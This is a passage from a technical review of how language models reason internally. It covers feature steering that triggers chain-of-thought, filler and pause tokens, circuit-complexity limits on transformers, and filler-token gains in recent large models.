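Models resemble people most in the transfer experiments. A prepared state can determine what a model does with an item that played no part in the preparation, and a state for one task can override instructions for another. Models resemble people less in what happens between tasks. A person's old task set may fade over a second or two, but a model's stored states for earlier text do not change, however long the user waits before the next message. The model may attend less to these states as more text follows, but that depends on the text, not the time. An experimenter can remove the influence of earlier turns on a model completely by deleting them, but cannot do the same with a person's earlier tasks.

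People show interference mostly by responding more slowly, but a model runs through the same layers for each token whether or not the task has just changed. Experimenters therefore have to look for interference in the model's errors, or in the probabilities it gives to the answers each task would require.

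## Triggering reasoning with one internal feature

A task vector makes a model do one particular task. Researchers can also steer a model into writing out its reasoning, whatever the question. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models by changing an internal state once, just before each model generated its first word. They did so even though the prompt included an instruction to answer without explaining.

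### Finding and raising a feature

He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that describes a model's internal states in a more readable form. Each number in an internal state usually plays a part in many unrelated things. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites the state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

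Here h is the state, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's activation. At any moment, most features have an activation of zero. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as computer code or arithmetic, by reading the text that activates it most.

The search for reasoning features began with 1,000 training questions from GSM8K. The model received each question with a direct prompt, which asked for the answer "without explanations", and with a reasoning prompt, which included "Let's think step by step" and listed three stages to work through. He and colleagues recorded every feature's activation as the model was about to choose its first token, and then calculated

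Δₖ = (mean of zₖ with the reasoning prompt) − (mean of zₖ with the direct prompt)

The features with the largest differences became candidates. These differences are only correlations, so He and colleagues also raised the candidates one at a time on training questions and kept those that consistently helped.

For a single feature, raising it amounts to

h′ = h + [φ(a + αm) − φ(a)] d

where a is the feature's raw value, m is its typical size, α is the strength of the push, and φ is the function that sets inactive features to zero. Suppose a is −1, m is 0.5 and α is 15, the strength used for Llama-3.1-8B. The feature is inactive, so φ(a) is zero. But a + αm is 6.5, so the state moves 6.5 units along d. He and colleagues made this change in one layer, at the first generated token only, and left the rest of the generation alone.

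The direction d is the same for every question, so the push cannot contain the answer to any of them. It can change the model's task set, but the model itself has to do any computation specific to a question.

Raising one feature was enough to trigger reasoning in the two Llama models. He et al. raised five features together in the Qwen models and ten in the Gemma models.

### More accuracy, but also more text

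These are the results on GSM8K, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
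| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Raising randomly chosen features does not have this effect. When He and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 26.1% and response length averaged 29 tokens over ten runs.

However, every steered model wrote at least four times as much as it did without steering. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17 tokens to 83, enough for several lines of arithmetic. Steering may therefore have produced much of that model's 48.8-point gain indirectly, by making it write more.

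He et al. emphasise that most steered models wrote less than they did with the reasoning prompt. This isn't good evidence that the models reasoned internally instead, because the reasoning prompt asked for three stages and a fixed closing sentence, so some of the extra text in those responses had nothing to do with calculation.

The paper does not test steering when the model can give only the answer. A test could raise the feature, start the reply with "The answer is", and let the model add only a number. If accuracy stayed well above that of an unsteered model under the same constraint, the feature would have a direct effect on accuracy, without written working. If the two scored the same, the gain from steering would depend on the written text. The 24.5% in the table is not quite the right baseline, because some of the "direct" replies were long enough to contain working. Mehrafarin and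 Konstas got only 9% from LLaMA 3.1 8B with replies of about one token.

Another of He and colleagues' experiments happens to come close to this test. They steered with a vector equal to the average difference between the model's whole internal states under the two prompts, rather than with chosen features. On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's output from 17 tokens to 88 and its accuracy to 68.4%. On a BIG-Bench Hard logic task about the order of three objects, the output stayed at three tokens and accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 56%. Gemma-3-4B's output length and accuracy on the logic task did not change. So this kind of steering helped Llama much more on the task where it lengthened the output, but the vector came from arithmetic questions and may not suit logic puzzles.

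Chen, Plaat and van Stein removed the written text in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*. They ran two small, older models on GSM8K questions, once with three worked examples in the prompt and once with the question alone. They copied SAE features from the first run into the second and measured how probable the correct answer became. The probability usually rose in the larger model, Pythia-2.8B, but did not rise reliably in the smaller one, Pythia-70M. In one setting with Pythia-2.8B, copying two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25 if the logarithm is natural.

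This apparently direct effect may not come from a task set. Both prompts contained the same question, so the copied features could include work on that question. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to prevent this. The worked examples also showed the model what kind of text follows a question, which could make any number more probable. Randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, which would be surprising if a few features held the reasoning state.

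### A feature or a first word?

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens included "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", a common opening for an explanation. Like "First," in Kojima and colleagues' experiments, it probably leads the model to continue with steps.

The feature could therefore work by changing the first word or by changing the stored states in the layers above the steered one, which later tokens can attend to. An experimenter could distinguish these by starting an unsteered model's response with "Let", but He and colleagues do not report doing so.

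Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, ran a control of this kind on a different type of steering. They trained a vector by rewarding correct answers to math problems, and added it to the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every token. No layer follows, so the vector can affect later computation only by changing which tokens the model writes. On six math benchmarks, it closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

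He and colleagues' feature acts in an earlier layer and may do more than choose a word, but the effect of its timing fits the simpler explanation that it only chooses a word. When they raised the single Llama feature at a later token instead of the first, accuracy quickly fell towards the unsteered level. By then, a reply may already have begun with "$16". When they raised ten features together, the effect faded more gradually at later tokens.

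Another reason for caution is that supposed reasoning features often respond to particular words, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into the web text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the combination. Another language model searched for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features and, for each one, found ordinary text that activated it and reworded reasoning that did not.

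Ma and colleagues argue that SAEs are prone to this because their training penalises activation. In a simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.3, from every activation and removes any smaller than that. A stock word such as "wait" with strength 1 keeps an activation of 0.7. But reasoning can take many forms, and if the same total strength is spread over 100 directions, each has a strength of about 0.1 and nearly all of them disappear.

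Ma and colleagues did not test the features used by He and colleagues, who had also checked whether their Llama feature merely tracked step-by-step wording. They asked the model to restate each problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, and the feature was less active than with the direct prompt. Prompts such as "Solve the problem carefully" did activate it. So the feature doesn't respond to every step-by-step format. It could still be a feature for starting a reply with "Let", since a model told to use "First" may well begin differently.

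One-time steering can also act on the stored states. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, changed these states once, using vectors built from written reasoning, and small models began to reason explicitly. Accuracy also improved, but the models wrote more steps, so it is again unclear how much of the gain came directly from the steering rather than from the extra steps.

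### Suppressing the features

He and colleagues also suppressed reasoning features while a model followed the reasoning prompt. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic task. The output stayed long, averaging 479 tokens on GSM8K compared with 421 without suppression.

They take this as evidence that the features contribute to reliable reasoning. The result also shows that a long reply is not enough for a correct answer. But we can learn little from it about the trigger. If the features only started the chain, suppressing them should have produced short, direct answers. Instead, the model still wrote at length and got the answers wrong.

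The suppression was also much broader than the steering. It covered 25 features instead of five and applied throughout the prompt and reply instead of at one token. This could damage the model's calculations in ways unrelated to a reasoning mode. He and colleagues compared their steering with steering random features, but report no such comparison for suppression.

Reasoning prompts may not depend much on the Llama feature. The feature's peak activation over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with the reasoning prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt. The difference was statistically significant, but the prompt accounted for only about 2% of the variation in activation (correlation 0.14). With the reasoning prompt, the standard deviation was 0.41, four times the mean, which suggests that the feature was close to zero in most chains. Raising it can start a chain, but models probably start most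 chains without it. Its activation also didn't predict whether the answer would be correct.

### Did a length limit spoil the science questions?

Reasoning prompts and steering mostly failed to help on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The last model in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained to write long chains of thought, and its results come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

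| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% (2) | 28.2% (43) | 20.7% (423) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.9% (2) | 44.9% (47) | 19.7% (495) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7% (7) | 24.7% (237) | 15.6% (508) |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8% (8) | 27.7% (418) | 18.8% (510) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.8% (3) | 21.7% (353) | 26.2% (291) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.3% (2) | 33.3% (18) | 24.4% (404) |
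| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34.3% (105) | 41.4% (3,742) | 42.9% (3,573) |

A limit on output length is a more likely explanation for the GPQA results than the one He and colleagues suggest, which is that GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen3-4B's replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12. Reply lengths vary much more when replies end naturally, so most of these probably reached a limit of 512 tokens. He and colleagues do not state a limit, but one would also explain why five of the first six models scored below chance, since a chain of reasoning cut off before its answer will usually count as wrong. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had room for thousands of tokens, gained from both steering and the reasoning prompt.

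Steering fits the same pattern. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 points in the two Qwen models and Gemma-3-4B, whose replies became long. In the other three of the first six models, the average reply stayed below 50 tokens and accuracy changed by 3 points or less. In some steered replies, the model wrote that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary. Accuracy did not clearly improve when models wrote little, which is weak evidence against a large direct effect on these questions.

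The same limit may have affected the GSM8K results. Qwen3-4B's replies to the reasoning prompt averaged 421 tokens, so some were probably cut off. If so, the reasoning prompt's 61.1% is too low, and steering only appears to match the reasoning prompt. The suppressed replies were even longer, so some of them may also have been cut off.

### Steering throughout the chain

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered models repeatedly instead of once. They studied nine pairs, each made up of a thinking model trained to write long chains and a base model without that training. Four of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. Four were trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's chains, and one was trained in both ways.

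For each pair, Venhoff and colleagues used a very small SAE to sort the sentences in the thinking model's chains into 5 to 15 kinds, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. For each kind, they then trained a vector that pushed the base model towards writing such sentences.

To solve a new problem, the two models run side by side on the same text. When they agree on the next token, the base model writes it. When they disagree, the SAE reads the thinking model's state and picks a kind of sentence, and the matching vector steers the base model as it writes the token. Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid model. They measured how much of the thinking model's advantage it recovers:

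recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On GSM8K, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered 94% of the gap (26.0 of 27.7 points). Over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and steered roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. For distilled models, they recovered an average of only 11%, although they steered between 12% and 24% of tokens.

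Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead have failed to capture what the distilled models do.

The method's success depended on both when it steered and which kind of sentence it steered toward. On two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the kind of sentence at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to 28% for the larger pair, and for the smaller pair it made the steered model worse than the base model.

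However, the base model had a lot of help from the thinking model, which read the problem and every word of the solution. Its disagreements with the base model showed exactly where a better model would have written something else. The interventions could in principle also pass on the answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few of them. A 300-token solution with steering on 10% of its tokens involves 30 choices, and 30 choices among even five vectors could carry about 70 bits, while a whole number below 1,000 needs only 10. The vectors are probably too imprecise to specify an answer, but choosing when to use them was still item-specific computation by a stronger model, so the base model did not reach 95.5% through a task set alone.

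Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, provide some evidence about timing without using steering. They collected eight replies to each of 250 mathematics problems from thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B. When the thinking version corrected itself, its replies were 27 percentage points more accurate than its other replies to the same problem. For the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. Thinking models may be better at correcting themselves at the right time, although this is only a correlation, and the model that labelled the replies was shown the right answers.

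He and colleagues' method and Venhoff and colleagues' method probably improve different things. Qwen2.5-32B's score of 69.5% without steering suggests that it was already writing out steps, so Venhoff and colleagues' repeated steering must have improved a chain the model would have written anyway. Raising He and colleagues' features usually added little once a model was following the reasoning prompt. Llama-3.3-70B's GSM8K score, for example, rose only from 96.1% to 96.5%.

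A state set once at the start may therefore be enough to begin a chain, but a good chain also needs changes along the way. A model can only check a result after writing it, and the right time to check varies by problem, so a task set cannot fix those moments in advance. Tikhonov and colleagues' car records showed a similar change of state during writing, on a much simpler task. Venhoff and colleagues' results show that well-timed steering works, but they did not test their vectors at the first token alone, so the results don't rule out that steering only at the start would also work.

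## Training small transformers to use filler tokens

A written chain gives a model extra tokens in which to compute and results that it can read back, while filler tokens, such as dots, give it only the extra tokens. Dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' control, but those models had never learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to use dots, and on one task the dots worked as well as a written chain.

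### The 3SUM task

The task is a version of 3SUM, a standard problem in computer science. The model receives a list of items, each a few digits long, and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 counts as 0 because its last digit is 0.

Suppose the list is A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One way to solve it is to add up every pair and look for the item that would bring the total to zero:

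| Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "True" because B, C and D add up to zero in both places. Each row can be filled in without looking at the others, so six people could each fill in one row at the same time.

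Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. Some models learned to answer immediately after the list. Others learned from a mixture in which half the examples had a written chain of pair sums before the answer and half had dots instead.

With six items of three digits each, models learned the task with or without dots. With twelve items, only the models that had dots or a written chain succeeded. The table also shows results for a second task, described below:

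| Text before the answer | 3SUM, twelve items | 2SUM-Transform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 78.7% |
| Filler | 100% | 93.6% |
| Written chain | 100% | 95.1% |

Pfau and colleagues describe the 66% as near random, presumably because one of the two answers was more common. The models without dots also trained for five times as many passes through the data, so their failure was not due to too little training.

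The dots can work, even though they carry no information themselves, because the model can use its internal states at each dot's position to process one row of the table. In one layer, it adds two items at that position, and in the next, it looks for a matching third item. At the final token, the model then only has to check whether it found a match at any dot.

A task set can't explain the gap between 66% and 100%. Every model had learned this one task from millions of examples, so the models without dots should have been just as well prepared for it.

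A further test suggests that the dots were not just a signal to answer. Pfau and colleagues took a model that had learned to solve lists of fourteen items with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original number. If the dots were only a signal, far fewer should have worked. On an easier version of the task that models could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

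In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs of items that add up to zero, but every digit has been shifted, and only the last token of the question identifies the shifts. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model processes the items before the shifts are available and needs later tokens to redo the work. The filler for this task alternated dots with a copy of the shifted items. Because that copy contains information about the question, the task is a weaker test of empty tokens than 3SUM.

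*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) examined a 3SUM model of the same size using the "logit lens", which converts a state partway through the network into a prediction of the next token. At the dots, the lower layers mostly predicted digits from the missing chain, while the last layer predicted a dot, often with the digit in second place. But the lists had only seven items, and Pfau and colleagues' models could solve lists of six without any dots. Bharadwaj's model had also trained on written chains, so the digits may be what it would have written rather than what it used to find the answer.

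### Why the type of training chain mattered

The models learned to use filler dots only when their training data also included written reasoning chains whose parts could be computed in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on fourteen-item lists with only filler before the answer, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as without filler.

Pfau and colleagues showed this by replacing the list of pair sums with a more flexible chain, which checks the first digits of three items and moves on to their second digits only if the first digits add up to zero modulo 10. Suppose the items are A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. A, B and C pass the first check, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, but fail the second, since 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. B, C and D pass both.

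Models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. The model from the ninth run exceeded 95% accuracy on ten-item lists, but it reached 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it probably made little use of them.

A model can pass an intermediate result back to its lower layers by writing it as a token, but not by writing a dot. Training on lists of pair sums therefore teaches a method that also works with dots, while the method learned from flexible chains depends on written results. People usually reason in the flexible way, so Pfau and colleagues doubted that ordinary text would teach models to use filler. Some larger models have since benefited from filler without special training.

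### Pause tokens

An earlier experiment had found that training matters. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a new "pause" token to a model's vocabulary and ignored the model's predictions at each pause. They introduced the token during pretraining (when the model learns from general text), fine-tuning (when it learns a particular task), or both. In pretraining, they inserted pauses at random places, equal to about a tenth of the text.

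These are results for their model with 1 billion parameters, using the better of 10 and 50 pauses in fine-tuning:

| Stage with pauses | SQuAD | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.4% | 26.9% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 40.2% | 28.8% | 6.9% |
| Pretraining only | 38.4% | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| Both | 55.9% | 34.8% | 8.5% |

SQuAD asks questions about a passage that the model can read. The large gain on SQuAD required pauses in both stages of training and disappeared in a model with 130 million parameters. The gain on GSM8K's word problems was about as large as the variation between runs. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to a model that had never trained with pauses didn't help.

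Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to compute quickly, and that fine-tuning does not easily undo this. Pauses may help on SQuAD because they let the model examine different parts of the passage in parallel.

Pauses may also have become part of the task set. Models trained with pauses in both stages still beat the standard model when Goyal and colleagues halved the number of pauses, but did much worse with none. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models had learned to answer after a pause.

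On SQuAD, pauses before the question gave 44.0%, compared with 55.9% for pauses after it. This comparison may not separate preparation from computation. A token normally can't carry information about what follows it, but Goyal and colleagues appear to have let the prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions, so even the pauses before the question could hold work on it.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial depth

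Theorists have asked what filler could do for a transformer under ideal training. They usually compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that computes an output from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

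Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review the proofs that connect transformers to circuits. A small circuit can perform each operation in a layer, such as multiplying numbers or averaging over tokens. If each layer requires a circuit of depth 10, a network with 32 layers requires a circuit of depth 320. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

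Three classes of problem matter here:

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | Those that circuits of fixed depth can solve if they also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| P | Those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length |

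In both kinds of circuit, a gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. TC⁰ contains everything in AC⁰ and more, and P contains everything in TC⁰. Most computer scientists believe P is larger than TC⁰, but according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody had proved it by August 2026.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have just enough digits to give each token its own position number. If the number of digits stays fixed however long the input is, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰.

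### What padding adds

Theorists call filler tokens "padding". If the number of padding tokens grows at most polynomially with the input's length, the circuit equivalent to the transformer gets wider but not deeper. A padded transformer therefore still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that padding lets transformers solve every problem in TC⁰. Their method gives each combination of choices its own token. In 3SUM with twelve items, there are 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 ways to choose a first, second and third item, including repeats, so the model can use 1,728 padding tokens to check every combination and then put the results together. Pfau and colleagues' models needed only about 12 × 12 = 144 tokens because attention can search for the third item.

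In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) reached a similar result by using padding tokens to represent the gates and wires of a circuit. Two transformer layers compute one level of gates. They proved that padded transformers with fixed precision can solve every problem in AC⁰, while unpadded ones can't solve them all. With growing precision, padded transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰, but London and Kanade could not prove that unpadded ones can't. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these limits hold for several types of attention and model width, provided the model has enough memory to tell positions apart.

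London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to find the parity of a string of bits, that is, whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. This is the same problem as Wei and colleagues' coin task, where each flip turns the coin over. Parity can be computed in parallel instead of one bit at a time. For the string 1011, the parallel method tests at the same time whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. The answers are yes, yes, yes and no. With each yes counted as 1 and each no as 0, alternately subtracting and adding gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

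Without pause tokens, the models performed at chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. With one pause token per bit, they did much better, but they needed the correct yes or no at each pause token as a hint during training. Models trained on the final answer alone did not beat chance at any length. As with 3SUM, the network had to learn a parallel method from examples of its parts.

### What writing and rereading adds

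When a model writes a token, the result of one forward pass becomes an input to the next. Goyal and colleagues estimate that M written tokens in a model with L layers allow roughly M × L sequential operations. Their larger model had 24 layers, so 50 written tokens would allow about 1,200 sequential layer operations, whereas 50 pause tokens would allow only 24.

How much a chain of thought helps a transformer depends on the chain's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a limited memory. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can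 solve exactly the problems in P.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step. Each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved along its memory tape. To find what is now at a given place on the tape, the model looks back to the machine's last visit there. This would be impossible with dots, because the model has to recover what the machine wrote from the earlier tokens.

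The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the rest, and a slightly unusual way of rescaling internal states. Real models spread their attention more widely, so the proof describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights and doesn't show that any existing model does it.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that increasing the number of steps from n to n^1.01, where n is the input length, lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. A similar increase from any larger starting number of steps has the same effect, under some mild conditions. The proof does not rely on the unproved belief that P is larger than TC⁰.

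The written tokens don't have to be words. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) trained models to reason in new tokens with no prior meaning. The models matched ordinary chains of thought on several benchmarks with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The model generates each token and then takes it as input, so the tokens can carry results from one step to the next. A fixed row of dots can't do this, although a string of the new tokens also looks like filler to a person.

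### Independent comparisons and dependent updates

A 3SUM problem with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, but each pair can be checked independently of the others. With a token for each pair, a transformer could in principle solve the problem in the same few layers it uses for twelve items.

Now suppose five cups stand in a row, ABCDE, and a list of instructions rearranges them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last cup to the front" then gives EBACD. The same two instructions in the opposite order give AEBCD, because each instruction acts on the row that the previous one produced. A model that writes down the row after every instruction needs only the latest row and the next instruction at each step, even if there are 1,000 instructions.

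*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a chain whose length grows in proportion to the number of instructions is enough for this task, and notes that the task is widely believed to be outside TC⁰. If it is, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the task correctly at every length without writing a chain, even if it gets a number of filler tokens that grows polynomially with the length.

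However, some tasks that people do in sequence can be done in parallel, such as parity and the apple problem, where a circuit can add 23, −20 and 6 all at once. Adding a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a longer sum is not necessarily more serial. An experimenter who wants updates that depend on earlier ones needs a task like the cups, where order matters and no fixed-depth shortcut is known.

Even the cup problem allows a partial shortcut, because "swap the first two" and "move the last cup to the front" can be combined into a single rearrangement before anyone looks at the cups. A model could combine 1,000 instructions into 500, then 250, and so on, until one remained after ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 32-layer network could in principle handle 65,536 instructions. There is still a theoretical limit, but it may be far beyond the length of any practical test. For other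 problems, such as deciding what follows from a large set of if-then rules, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

### The prediction for experiments

A task set adds no layers to the network, and filler tokens add width but no depth. Even together, they should not be able to replace written steps as the number of dependent updates grows. The written chain has to grow with the number of updates.

The prediction applies to models with a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers* (2026) reviews models that run the same layers repeatedly, which increases serial depth without writing out intermediate steps. Such a model might handle more updates with filler than an ordinary transformer.

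A model can also make mistakes in its written steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. Falling accuracy on long chains is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped using them. An experimenter would need to compare how quickly accuracy falls when the model writes out steps, writes filler or answers directly.

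The theory does not predict where accuracy will start to fall. A transformer that provably can't solve every case of a problem may still solve most of them, and training may not find suitable weights even when they provably exist. For example, the two Llama models that scored so differently on sums of the form A − B + C have the same number of layers.

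## Filler tokens and repeated questions in large models

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that a commercial model gained nothing from a row of dots in place of its chain of thought, and most other tests of filler on models from that period also found no benefit. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that several newer models do better with filler, without any special training to use it.

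He tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, on 907 mostly easy math competition problems, such as finding the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately and got 45.2% of the problems right. It got 51.0% right when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, and 51.2% when the prompt contained each problem five times.

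Greenblatt forced the model to answer immediately. The prompt began with ten solved problems and told the model to give only a number, and he started the reply with "Answer:". The model could not write out steps, so whatever improved its answers happened while it processed the prompt.

The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. Rows of dots gave 50% and 300 words of placeholder Latin gave 51%. The amount of filler mattered more, but adding more eventually stopped helping. Counting to 30 gave 49.0%, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300.

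Greenblatt also generated arithmetic expressions such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". Here −35 × 23 is −805, which becomes −27 after the division and 1,836 after the next multiplication. Then −65 − 1,836 is −1,901, and 133 − −1,901 is 2,034. Five of the six operations need an earlier result or supply a later one in a single sequence, and only 77 − −56 stands apart. On problems like this, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, and ten copies of the problem raised it to 59.8%.

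Filler adds almost no serial depth, so it can't have allowed a longer sequence of operations. The sequence must already have fitted into the model's layers, and the filler presumably helped the model carry it out more reliably. The gain on the competition problems could also come entirely from better arithmetic. Greenblatt's results don't settle this, though he guesses that repeating a problem helps in other ways too.

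Filler tokens are a poor substitute for a chain of thought. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, 45.4 points more than with neither reasoning nor filler. Counting to 300 instead of reasoning raised its score by 5.8 points, about an eighth of that gain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gained slightly more than Opus 4.5, but many other models gained less or nothing. These are some of the results on the competition problems:

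| Model | Problem once | Problem, then counting to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain, improving from 19.2% to 21.9% with repetition. Filler sometimes lowered accuracy. On the arithmetic expressions, counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%.

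### A promise of extra space

The filler prompt also told the model that filler tokens would follow the problem "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". A reader suggested that Opus 4.5 might have taken this as a sign that a correct answer was expected. If so, the gain would come from something like a task set, and the 300 numbers would be irrelevant.

Greenblatt tested this by varying the promise and the filler separately:

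| | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| Promise of filler and extra space | 45.8% | 51.1% |

Filler added 5.2 points without the promise (50.4 − 45.2) and 5.3 points with it (51.1 − 45.8), an average of 5.25. The promise added 0.6 points without filler and 0.7 with it, an average of 0.65. The interaction, or how much the promise changed the effect of the filler, was 0.1 points (5.3 − 5.2). Out of 907 problems, these effects amount to about 48 problems for the filler, 6 for the promise, and 1 for the interaction.

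So the promise alone produced almost none of the gain. Opus 4.5 also scored 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens", a label that gives a model little reason to use them.

The estimates are less exact than they look. Greenblatt's p-value for the main comparison, about 4 in 10 million, implies a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points. If the margin for the promise is similar, the promise could still add two or three points, and the estimate of the interaction is even less certain.

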